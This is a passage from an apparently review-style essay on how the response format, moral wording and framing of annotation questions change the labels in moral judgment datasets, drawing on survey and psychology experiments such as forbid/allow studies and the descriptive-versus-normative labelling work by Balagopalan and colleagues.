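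Annotators can also disagree often about particular comparisons even when alpha is high. The alpha for Park and colleagues' ratings was 0.74, but one annotator's ratings matched the order that the other two gave to actions paired with the same image only 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement rose to 79.9 percent when they excluded the scenarios with the most varied ratings. They keep these scenarios in the dataset, which is better for anyone who wants to see where people disagree.

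Section-wide averages over many annotators can look more impressive still. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students to rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order. The items included 25 from MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios. To measure agreement, they model each rating as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

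where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the item, $\beta_j$ is the rater's tendency to score high or low, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from the items. For one rater and for the mean of $k$ raters, it is

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + (\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/k}$$

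For the MoralChoice items on the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the mean of all twelve students was 0.949. These formulas imply about 0.61 for a single student and 0.82 for the mean of three, the panel size in many datasets. The high reliability of the twelve-student mean indicates that another twelve similar students would produce similar means, but the students may still have disagreed with one another.

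Across all 150 items, the choice of scale made little difference to the students' reliability, which was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 on the three scales. It had somewhat more effect on how closely AI models matched the students' means. On the MoralChoice items, that agreement was 0.891 on the 0–5 scale, 0.843 on 0–10 and 0.857 on 0–100. Li and colleagues didn't include a yes/no condition and allowed fractions on every scale, so their experiment tests the effect of a scale's range, not of how many answers are available.

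### One choice or several ratings

Grading can also replace a choice between categories. Liga and colleagues originally asked annotators to name the one standard that distinguished the two phrases in a pair: moral, prudential, etiquette, aesthetic or epistemic (concerning evidence). They replaced this question with five separate ratings from 0 to 3, so that an annotator who saw a rude remark as both unkind and bad manners could give high ratings for both morality and etiquette. The instructions told annotators torn between two standards to rate both 2 rather than give one a 3 and the other a 0.

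The new form made mixed cases visible. Of the 89 pairs the researchers had written as moral, nine failed their test because too few annotators rated the moral standard above all the others. The old form would have made annotators pick one standard for each pair, so some of these nine might have shown a clear majority. Nobody can check this, because the researchers changed the form before any annotator had returned the old one. The ratings also concern the kind of standard involved, not whether an act is wrong.

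### Layout effects and the models trained on them

Screen layout can also matter, as the tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues showed. One of the five designs put "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen and let people select both of the first two, while the other four asked about each label separately. The single screen produced the lowest shares of "hate speech" and "offensive language" labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

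They then trained copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each design. Accuracy on a test set that pooled all five designs varied by only about three percentage points for offensive language and two for hate speech. But models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. For offensive language, predictions from the model trained on the single-screen labels agreed less with those of the other four (alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than the other four did with each other (0.86 to 0.90).

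This is better evidence of a design effect than the noisy differences between majority labels, because each model learned from about 6,750 answers, which should average out much of the chance variation. The pattern didn't appear for hate speech, where the predictions from all five designs differed by similar amounts. Models did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from the others, so there is no sign that each model learned a distinct concept of offensiveness.

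The annotators identified hate speech and offensive language rather than giving moral verdicts. A similar effect is plausible in moral annotation, because people need a threshold for "wrong" just as they need one for "offensive", but its size could be quite different.

### Asking the same people in both formats

Gautheron, Quinton and colleagues (2023), in *Paradigm constraints on moral decision-making dynamics*, come closest to a direct test with moral questions. They asked 103 students in France to respond to 60 moral statements, for example on whether one can trust strangers to do good. Each statement had a positive and a negative wording, and each wording appeared in both formats. In one format, students clicked one of two boxes, "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree". In the other, they could click anywhere on a continuous bar between those two answers.

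On the continuous bar, 44 percent of answers fell outside the areas the two boxes had covered. Many students therefore gave more nuanced answers when they could. When the researchers split the bar at its middle, 15 percent of answers were on the opposite side from the same student's two-box answer.

The threshold model predicts changes among people close to the middle, but some of the changes came from people further away. Gautheron and colleagues found that even among continuous answers near the ends of the bar, 11 percent were on the opposite side. Together, the figures imply a rate of about 20 percent for the more moderate answers. A shift in threshold can explain a move from slight disagreement to agreement, but it can hardly explain a move from one extreme to the other, which looks more like a misreading, a slip or a change of mind.

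Slips were quite likely, because the students answered 240 times and saw a "Faster" message if they stopped moving the mouse for half a second. Gautheron and colleagues report good reliability overall, but nobody answered the same sentence twice in the same format, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed even if the format had stayed the same. I would treat 15 percent as an upper estimate of how often the format changed which side an answer fell on in this experiment. The effect on majority labels could be much smaller, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

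The format may also have influenced how the students thought. Those who started with the two boxes gave more extreme answers overall. In a second experiment, with 65 students, the format varied at random between statements. The mouse moved further from the centre in the two-box format, starting 3 percent of the way through each trial. Gautheron and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the format constrains a decision well before people make it. However, the early difference was tiny, and in the first experiment a difference appeared only after 61 percent of the trial. The effect of starting with the two boxes is easier to interpret, and it is another reason to use a split ballot.

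No published split-ballot experiment appears to have compared the labels that yes/no questions and graded scales produce for the same moral cases. Such an experiment could locate the rating at which people start to call an act wrong. If 80 percent of one group answered "wrong" and only 60 percent of the other gave a rating above the midpoint, some people would evidently call acts wrong that they rate at or below the midpoint. Splitting graded ratings at the midpoint would then produce different labels from a yes/no question.

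## "Wrong", "forbidden", "acceptable": the choice of moral term

Researchers have to choose a moral term as well as a response format. MM-SCALE annotators rated how "acceptable" an action was, the ETHICS labels mark scenarios as "wrong", and Scruples annotators chose the "less ethical" of two actions. Anyone who pools such datasets assumes that these terms elicit roughly the same judgments.

### Four words for condemning an act

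O'Hara and colleagues tested that assumption on 740 people in the United States. Each person read 15 vignettes about runaway trolleys, victimless acts such as incest, harm and offence (a lost wallet, sex in public), deception, drunk driving, and disgusting ways of eating. After each vignette, participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The researchers randomly assigned each person one adjective for the whole session and added "morally" before it for half the sample.

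| Average rating | Wrong | Inappropriate | Forbidden | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 vignettes | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.45 |
| Victimless acts | 6.17 | 6.31 | 6.17 | 5.60 |
| Disgusting eating | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

The choice of adjective explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings. It had no detectable effect on ratings of the vignettes about deception, drunk driving, or harm and offence, although the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects. The order of the trolley vignettes mattered more. Their average rating was 3.73 among people who first read about diverting the trolley onto a side track, and 4.90 among people who read that version last.

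Adding "morally" to "wrong" lowered the overall average from 5.76 to 5.57. The effect was clear only for the disgusting meals, where the average fell from 4.09 to 3.37. A plausible reason is that "wrong", unlike "morally wrong", covers bad manners. O'Hara and colleagues expect similar effects wherever customs, rather than formal rules or laws, govern behaviour. Datasets like Social Chemistry contain many everyday situations of this kind, so the effect could matter more to dataset builders than its average size suggests.

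### From a lower average to a different label

Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, close to the spread for many of these vignettes, and that everyone who rates an act above the midpoint of 5 would condemn it in a yes/no answer. When the average falls from 5.81 to 5.45, as it did between "wrong" and "blameworthy", the share condemning the act falls from about 63 to 57 percent. Most of the whole pool still condemns the act, since a drop of this size reverses the majority only when the average starts less than 0.36 points above the midpoint. But with panels of three, the chance of a condemning majority falls from 69 to 61 percent, so a hundred such cases would get about eight fewer condemning labels.

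Wording didn't move the group averages for the victimless and disgusting acts across the midpoint, but it did move the average for at least one vignette across it. Sloppy eating in public averaged 5.52 without "morally" and 4.44 with it. Under the assumptions above, the share condemning it would fall from 58 to 41 percent, and the majority label would flip. This shift isn't visible in the group average, which also includes a vignette about eating the same way in private that people rated far below the midpoint with either wording.

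The adjective also moved some vignettes to the midpoint or past it. Averaging the published figures over the order of the vignettes and the use of "morally" gives three examples:

| Average rating | Wrong | Inappropriate | Forbidden | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Cannibalism | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Eating sloppily in public | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

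An average of 4.9 is too close to 5 to show which side a larger sample would favour. Still, the label could depend on the adjective in three of the 15 vignettes. People were divided about all three whichever adjective they saw, so the adjective only changed which side won a close vote. A soft label would show that division.

### The law and the word "should"

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, object to the conclusion that wording hardly matters. Participants in the earlier experiment by O'Hara and colleagues saw every version of every dilemma, so they may have guessed the experiment's purpose. The groups of vignettes always came in the same order, so judgments of one group could have influenced judgments of the next. Even a small effect may reflect a real difference in meaning. O'Hara and colleagues concede that presenting such varied cases in a fixed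 order may have biased the results towards finding no effect.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal also noticed that the earlier wording effects had appeared for sloppy eating and consensual incest, but not for killing, drunk driving or keeping someone's wallet. The last three have fairly obvious legal consequences. Sloppy eating does not, and they argue that consensual incest has no clear ones either. Perhaps people had partly been judging what the law allows, so the choice of word affected their answers only when an act had no clear legal consequences.

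To test this, they gave each of 660 online participants three versions of a dilemma in which someone commits a smaller wrong to prevent a greater one. One version said the act was legal, another said it carried four years in jail, and a third didn't mention the law. Participants judged every version with six terms: wrong, blame, impermissible, unacceptable, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant harsher judgments, the average was 3.35 for the legal act, 3.90 when the law went unmentioned, and 4.37 for the illegal act.

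The law affected ratings for all six terms, although the researchers had predicted that it would affect only those with a legal flavour, such as "impermissible". It explained 3.1 percent of the variation in ratings of impermissibility and between 1.5 and 1.8 percent for the other terms, so its influence was small throughout but about twice as large for "impermissible". An annotator asked whether Dana's snooping is "permissible" might still think more about privacy law than one asked whether it is "wrong". Some annotators may even take the first question to be about what the rules are, which the next section discusses.

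"Should" and "best action" drew harsher answers than the other four terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these terms draw attention to the sacrifice of one person for a greater good, which people condemn more strongly to avoid looking cold. A simpler explanation is that some participants may think the sacrifice is permissible but not required. They would deny both that the act is wrong and that the person *should* do it. Because the scale counts a denial of "should" as condemnation, the same opinion looks harsher under "should" than under "wrong".

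*Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* raises a similar problem with "appropriate", a common word in trolley experiments. An act can be forbidden, required, or permissible without being required, and "appropriate" doesn't make clear whether the question is about permission or duty. But the logical differences between moral terms don't fully explain how people answer. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite an experiment in which more people said that a trolley should be diverted than said that diverting it was permissible, even though a person presumably shouldn't do what isn't permissible.

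The results were weaker when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal grouped the data by dilemma instead of by participant. Adding the choice of term to the statistical model no longer improved its fit significantly, and the special sensitivity of "impermissible" to the law disappeared. Grouping by dilemma is more relevant to labels, because a label belongs to a case. But the experiment used only five basic dilemmas, all about sacrifice, so it offers limited evidence either way about other cases.

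Unlike an annotator who sees only "wrong", a participant in this design answers six versions of a question about the same act. The participant can see that the researchers want to compare the words, and may start to draw distinctions between them. O'Hara and colleagues gave each person a single term, so their experiment is a better guide to how much a dataset would change if its makers picked another word.

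### Where wrongness and blame come apart

Cushman systematically varied what the person in the story wanted and believed, which neither of those two experiments did. In one of his scenarios, Jenny and a partner are welding a sculpture. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether the partner is burned. Each of his eight scenarios has versions for all eight combinations of these factors.

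A separate group of 160 people answered each question on a seven-point scale. One group rated how wrong the behaviour was, another placed it between "permissible" and "forbidden", and two others said how much blame or punishment the person deserved. The table shows how much of the variation between versions each fact explained:

| | Belief that harm will follow | Desire for harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
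| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Beliefs and desires mattered most for all four questions, but the outcome mattered far more for blame and punishment than for wrongness and permissibility. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal reverse this result, saying that outcomes drive judgments of wrongness. The review by Kupfer et al. reports the same direction as the original paper. The percentages concern average ratings of the 64 vignettes and leave out differences between people, so individual answers would be harder to predict.

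Ratings of wrongness and blame differed in two kinds of case. When Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, the lack of harm lowered blame more than wrongness, and when she burned her partner by accident, the harm raised blame more than wrongness. Across all versions combined, average ratings of wrongness and blame didn't differ significantly, so comparing only the overall averages would have missed these differences.

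"Blame" can also mean simply "cause", as when people blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. If participants had read it that way, they would have paid attention to outcomes. Cushman's results make this explanation unlikely, because punishment depended on outcomes almost as much as blame did, and "punish" has no such second meaning.

In a further experiment, Jenny's partner always suffered a burn, but in half the versions the partner let go of the metal in time and then picked up another hot piece, so Jenny didn't cause the burn. Whether she caused it explained 56 percent of the variation in blame but only 6 percent of the variation in wrongness. People blamed a would-be attacker less when the victim came to harm in some other way than when the victim escaped unhurt. A developer who took "deserves blame" to mean "acted wrongly" would probably think such labels were annotator errors.

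O'Hara and colleagues found no effect of wording in their drunk-driving vignettes, in which the driver ignores a stoplight and kills a pedestrian, misses one, or drives through when nobody is there. If blame is more sensitive to outcomes, ratings of "blameworthy" should have differed more between these versions than ratings of "wrong" did. However, each participant rated all three versions in a row and could see that the driver had done the same thing each time, whereas Cushman's participants saw only one version of each scenario. Most of the drunk-driving averages were also around 7 or higher, which left little room for the worst outcome to raise them.

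Malle cites another study, by Kneer and Machery (2019), in which luck modestly affected ratings of permissibility, wrongness and blame, permissibility the least. The difference that Cushman found may therefore depend on the study design. It is still the best evidence that two moral words can elicit different judgments, because the same change in the facts affected ratings for the two words differently.

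### Is "permissible" the opposite of "wrong"?

In Cushman's data, permissibility and wrongness are practically the same judgment. Malle's scheme separates them, treating permissibility as a norm judgment, usually about future acts, and wrongness as a judgment about intentional acts already done. Malle looked at 100 random uses of "morally wrong" in a large collection of American English, and only one referred to arguably unintentional behaviour.

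An experiment with a trolley dilemma gives some support for this division. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked some people whether it was permissible to divert the trolley, saving several people and letting one die, and 65 percent said yes. In another group, 49 percent called the act morally wrong, compared with the roughly 35 percent expected if "wrong" just meant "not permissible".

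Both questions give the same majority label, since 65 percent said that diverting the trolley was permissible and 51 percent did not call it wrong. But the first majority looks reasonably clear, while the second is close to an even split. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the question about permissibility came before the character's decision and the question about wrongness came after it. Chance may also explain some of it, since Malle and colleagues had only 316 participants across two experiments and several conditions. They also found that people generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, yet blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing, so annotators who label an action "permissible" may still blame the person who takes it.

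Even "bad" and "wrong" can produce different judgments. Malle describes a study by Linke (2012) in which people judged a theft of $1,000 worth of clothes committed by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they found the theft, but not how morally wrong they found it. A badness scale might therefore measure loyalty as well as disapproval in scenarios about partners, friends and relatives, which are common in many datasets of everyday situations.

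### The missing comparison with "acceptable"

O'Hara and colleagues tested four terms for condemning an act and none for approving of it, so they didn't compare "wrong" with "acceptable". That comparison matters most for anyone combining a dataset like ETHICS with one like MM-SCALE. "Wrong" and "acceptable" look like opposites, so a person who says no to one should say yes to the other.

Survey research gives good reason to doubt that people treat "not allow" and "forbid" as equivalent. In Rugg's experiment on speeches against democracy, about a fifth of people were apparently willing neither to allow the speeches nor to forbid them. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* attributes this to people who don't care much about the issue. Its four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported the idea that indifferent people reject both proposals because they don't want to forbid the thing or endorse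 it.

Indifference of this kind could create a consensus out of almost nothing. Imagine ten annotators who read that Dana glanced at a notification on her partner's phone. One disapproves, one approves, and eight have no real opinion and answer "no" to whatever they are asked to affirm. Here are the results of two yes/no questions:

| | Is it wrong? | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1 |
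| No | 9 | 9 |
| Majority label | not wrong | not acceptable |

Each label has 90 percent agreement, and the two labels contradict each other. A soft label wouldn't reveal the problem, because both questions give the same lopsided split. The example is deliberately extreme, and moral words may not work like "forbid" and "allow". An annotator who doesn't care about the notification might still call it "acceptable", because the word sets a low bar. The survey results show that the danger is real, but not how often it arises in moral annotation.

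Forbid/allow experiments suggest that the size of the wording effect would vary a lot. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* analysed all such experiments since 1940. The average effect was quite large and held across questions, but effect sizes differed enormously, partly depending on how complex the issue was. In *Answering attitudinal questions*, Chessa and Holleman (2007) studied questions closer to morality, about medical and ethical issues, and analysed both people's answers and how long they took to give them. They attribute the asymmetry to a higher threshold for agreeing to a ban. Agreeing to forbid something feels extreme, so people look for extra arguments before they commit to it.

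*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes that questions with "forbid" and questions with "allow" are equally valid measures of an attitude. This matters for manufactured consensus because, if the same is true of "wrong" and "acceptable", a dataset builder couldn't dismiss a conflict between the two questions' labels by calling one question defective.

The verb may change what people think as well as how they answer. In *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 people in three experiments read arguments for and against genetically modified crops, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those who had to consider forbidding these things judged the arguments on both sides more evenly than those who had to consider allowing them, and moved further from their original opinions. The effect may be weaker for annotators because they don't usually read arguments, but they do have to come up with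 their own considerations.

"Allow" is also the vaguer verb, since it can mean lifting a ban or not imposing one. Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2018), in *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers*, offer this as one reason for a small difference among 31,112 users of a Dutch website that helps people decide how to vote. Users gave no opinion 4.6 percent of the time when a proposal contained a positive term and 4.1 percent when it contained a negative counterpart such as "abolish". The negative versions also always proposed a change to the current situation, which may have made them easier to answer.

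### Asking how right an act is

In one experiment, Navarick reversed the polarity of a moral question. Participants rated how "morally right" it was to kill one person to save several others in five dilemmas, and rated how "morally wrong" it was on a separate scale. The people saved were strangers, cousins or the participant's own children, and the person killed was a firefighter or a bank robber.

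Ratings of rightness changed more with who was saved, and ratings of wrongness changed more with who died. The scales were therefore not mirror images, because a change that raised one did not always lower the other by the same amount. Navarick proposes that "right" makes people think of what they ought to do and focus on those who benefit, while "wrong" makes them think of what they must not do and focus on the victim.

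Reversing the numbers on one scale therefore wouldn't reproduce the other. Suppose a dataset contains two versions of a dilemma, one where the sacrifice saves strangers and one where it saves the participant's children. Ratings of wrongness would make the two look more alike than ratings of rightness would. Navarick used graded scales and sacrificial dilemmas, so it remains unclear how much asking about rightness instead of wrongness would change yes/no labels for everyday conduct. A later section describes the effect of reversing a yes/no question put to people.

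People may also be reluctant to give any answer that sounds like an excuse. *Reluctance to Downplay* presents experiments suggesting that people avoid indicating that one offence is less bad than another because they could seem not to take such offences seriously. An annotator who has to call a minor lie "acceptable" could feel the same discomfort, and might feel less if they only had to deny that it is "seriously wrong". The experiments didn't compare these two terms, so this is a guess.

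Some scales, like the one in MM-SCALE, name both poles instead of using only a positive or a negative word. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, compared these three formats for ratings of how readable a text was. People generally gave the same answers on the two-sided scale as to the positive question, but expressed more favourable opinions when the question was negative. If moral ratings follow the same pattern, annotators would look more lenient when rating how "wrong" an act is than when placing it between "unacceptable" and "acceptable". Cushman's results don't fit this neatly, since the facts of a case affected ratings from "permissible" to "forbidden" in almost exactly the same way as ratings of wrongness. But answers on two such scales can still differ in overall harshness, which determines which side of a cutoff a case falls on.

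## Asking for a fact, a personal verdict or what most people think

Once researchers have settled on a moral term, they still have to decide what annotators should judge and from whose standpoint. They could ask at least four questions about Dana:

| Question | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Did Dana read the messages without permission? | A feature of the case |
| Did Dana break the rule "Never read a partner's messages without permission"? | A violation of a stated rule |
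| Do you think it was wrong of Dana to read them? | The annotator's own verdict |
| Would most people think it was wrong? | A guess about other people's verdicts |

People often give different answers when asked for a fact, a personal verdict or what most people think, so answers to one question may not be valid answers to another. The differences are easy to overlook because the first two questions seem to have the same answer by definition, and the last two have the same answer for anyone who shares the majority view and knows it.

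### From a feature to a broken rule

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether answers to the first question can stand in for answers to the second. They wrote four short codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For example, a dog broke the code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, they picked 2,000 images or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present.

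In the descriptive condition, annotators said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code, counting a violation whenever an annotator had reported at least one feature. In the normative condition, annotators read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, and nobody worked in both conditions for the same code.

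Annotators found fewer violations in the normative condition, where they had to say whether something violated the code. The average share of violations was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. Annotators also reported 11 of the 12 features less often in this condition, so they seemed to see the facts differently, not just apply the code differently.

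The gap varied a lot between items. For meals, 37.8 percent of images got significantly different answers in the two conditions, rising to 63 percent among images whose features people disagreed about. For comments, 3.5 percent of items did. Chance alone could produce that many at the 5 percent significance level the researchers used, although with twenty answers per condition the test would detect only large differences. Of the four datasets, the comments are the most similar to the short texts in moral annotation, but they provide the weakest evidence about individual items.

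### Why people might be lenient about violations

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators gave the benefit of the doubt. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has only misdescribed it, while someone who wrongly finds a violation could harm its owner. Suppose an annotator believes with confidence $p$ that the dog is large. If a false accusation has a cost of $c_a$ and a missed violation has a cost of $c_m$, the annotator minimises the expected cost by finding a violation only when

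$$p > \frac{c_a}{c_a + c_m}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 percent. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the cutoff rises to 67 percent. If annotators' confidence about one dog is spread evenly between 40 and 80 percent, three quarters of them would find a violation with the first cutoff but only a third with the second. The majority label would flip even though nobody's view of the dog had changed.

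*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a review of how researchers handle disagreement between annotators, interprets the result similarly. It suggests that people respond to the consequences they have in mind, such as penalising someone for breaking a dress code. The leniency hypothesis also fits the larger gap for disputed images, since a higher cutoff matters most in close cases. But Balagopalan and colleagues didn't vary the penalty. A direct test would be to tell some annotators that a violation leads to a warning and others that it leads to eviction.

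The researchers tested several other explanations, including that annotators in the normative condition knew more about the setting. Skin exposure that seems high for an office might seem normal for a night out. So they gave a third group the context, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", without asking about violations. This group's labels still differed from the normative ones, and for meals and dogs the added context did not significantly change the descriptive labels.

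Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, also had no significant effect, unlike the reversed wording in the forbid/allow experiments. It also made little difference whether people judged the violation before or after the features. Both checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed small effects. Differences in age and gender between the groups didn't explain the gap.

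The researchers recruited people for the conditions in successive batches instead of assigning them at random, so the comparison is slightly weaker than a true split ballot. The "any one of three" rule could also have inflated the number of descriptive violations. If annotators mistakenly reported each absent feature 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of their answers for a blameless item would count as violations. But the rule can't explain why people reported the individual features more often.

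Annotators may also have answered a looser question than the one in the code. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, a plain-language account of the experiment, describes the task as judging whether the dogs were fit to be in an apartment. An annotator who understood the task that way could approve a large but placid dog.

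This was easier because the features were vague. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) uses legal scholars' distinction between rules, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. The codes were written as rules, but "large" and "high skin exposure" work more like standards and leave a lot to the annotator's discretion. As Balagopalan and colleagues point out, vagueness alone would have affected both conditions equally, but it gives annotators room to be lenient. A code that banned dogs above 20 kilograms, with the weight printed under each photo, would presumably produce a smaller gap.

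### Models trained on the wrong question

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of violations. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations in all four settings. Accuracy fell about as much as it does from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For comments, switching a small language model to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while replacing it with a larger model trained on descriptive labels improved it by 2.1 percent. But the comment results were noisy, and which of these two models did better varied between training runs.

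This test treats the direct judgments as correct. If the descriptive labels had been the standard, the models trained on direct judgments would presumably have looked too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues consider it an open question whether people should establish the facts and then apply the rule, or reach a judgment and then justify it. They note that juries usually announce a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact.

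None of the four codes was a moral rule, and an annotator can think that Dana broke a rule without thinking that she did wrong. The experiment therefore covers only the step from the first question to the second. It is still a reason to be cautious about inferring "wrong" from a checklist of features such as "involves deception" or "breaks a promise", because annotators might well condemn fewer of those cases if asked directly.

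### Personal opinions and shared standards

Moral questions also differ in whether they ask for an annotator's own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should either encourage personal opinions or discourage them, and say which they have done. Descriptive annotation, in their sense, surveys people's beliefs, and a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs this kind. Balagopalan and colleagues use the same name for questions about features. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a standard from written guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A company that wants to enforce its content policy needs this kind.

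To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

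Only the detailed guidelines raised agreement. People who saw just a short definition agreed no more than people who gave their own opinions, even though their question was about criteria rather than personal feelings. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. The correction for chance doesn't explain the gap, because the published figures imply similar chance agreement in all three groups, between 67 and 71 percent. The researchers deliberately chose posts that had split an earlier panel two to one, so agreement was unusually low to begin with and guidelines had plenty of room to raise it.

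The annotators agreed about which posts met the criteria, so the kappa of 0.78 reflects a manufactured consensus only if a developer reads the labels as a record of what people find hateful. Most of that agreement disappears when annotators give their personal opinions instead. Prescriptive labels have the advantage that anyone can read the guidelines and object to them. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets that weren't intended to survey opinions but whose instructions are too loose to impose a standard.

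Balagopalan and colleagues reply that both approaches still ask about facts, because neither asks annotators whether a post violates a policy. The difference is small, since a post that meets the criteria for hate speech would violate any policy that bans hate speech. But if their leniency hypothesis is right, the word "violates" alone could make annotators more reluctant to flag a post.

### Guessing what most people think

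Röttger and colleagues told the first group to disregard whether other people would find a post hateful. Many moral questions come without such an instruction, and some ask for the common view outright. This can raise agreement without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 people think Dana's act was wrong, and 90 of the 100 correctly guess that most people do:

| | Do you think it was wrong? | Would most people think it was wrong? |
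|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 90 |
| No | 40 | 10 |
| Pairs who agree | 52% | 82% |
| Chance that a panel of three is unanimous | 28% | 73% |

At least 30 of the 40 people who see nothing wrong with the act answer yes to the second question. Their two answers are consistent, because the second question is about what most people think, a fact that people on both sides can know. If everyone were perfectly informed, they would all answer yes for any act that 51 percent of people condemn. High agreement on this question therefore shows how well people know each other's views, but very little about how much they share them.

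The second label is accurate as long as it is worded "most people would think this wrong". A developer misinterprets it by shortening it to "wrong" and reading the 90 percent as the share of people who condemn the act.

People can also misjudge what most others think. If only 40 of the 100 condemned the act but 90 believed that most people did, the label would be "wrong" by nine to one, even though most of the 100 did not condemn the act. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance, and it is most likely where people keep their real views to themselves.

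The question "Is it wrong?" doesn't specify whose view to give, so annotators may answer different questions. In the original example, if half the people gave their own verdict and the other half guessed the majority's, about 75 of the 100 would answer yes, a share that neither question would produce on its own. Paid annotators may have a reason to guess the majority's verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues, for instance, accepted only workers whose previous employers had approved over 98 percent of their work. A worker who suspects that employers reject unusual answers might give the answer they expect from most people.

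Social Chemistry 101 asks about the common view separately. Annotators estimate what portion of people probably agree with each rule by choosing one of five answers: under 1 percent, about 5 to 25 percent, about 50 percent, about 75 to 90 percent, or over 99 percent. This preserves more information than a yes/no question about the majority would, because annotators can mark a rule as controversial whichever side they are on. But the steps are coarse. An annotator who knew that the true share was 60 percent would still have to choose between "about 50" and "about 75 to 90".

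These estimates are still guesses about other people, and collecting more of them doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses a subset of Social Chemistry in which 50 annotators labelled each of 400 rules. An average of 50 guesses is much steadier than an average of three, but it will still be wrong if the annotators share a misconception about what people think. A model trained on the rules, such as Delphi, can't correct this error by learning the estimates more precisely.

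The rules themselves aren't a record of what people think either. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) took 450 situations from Social Chemistry, each with a rule condemning the act, such as one beginning "it is rude to". The study rewrote the situations with named characters and had 871 people judge them, with at least three people per situation. These raters found 78 percent of the situations socially inappropriate and 73 percent morally wrong. Another panel would probably find some of the other 27 percent morally wrong, since each situation had so few raters. Some of the original rules may also have concerned manners, which people can enforce without thinking a breach immoral.

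Rai and colleagues also used the same list of reactions to ask what observers would do about each act and what they should do. People expected observers to gossip but didn't think they should. Annotators asked what people generally do can thus give an answer that they reject as a moral standard.

A dataset can separate annotators' own verdicts from their guesses about what most people think by asking for both. The Computational Social Science Lab's *Commonsensicality* describes a similar approach in Whiting and Watts's study of common sense, which analysed ratings of 4,407 claims by 2,046 people. A claim scored highly only if people agreed about it and assumed that others agreed. With both answers, researchers could distinguish an act that nearly everyone condemns from one that nearly everyone believes others condemn.

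### The same cases with different questions

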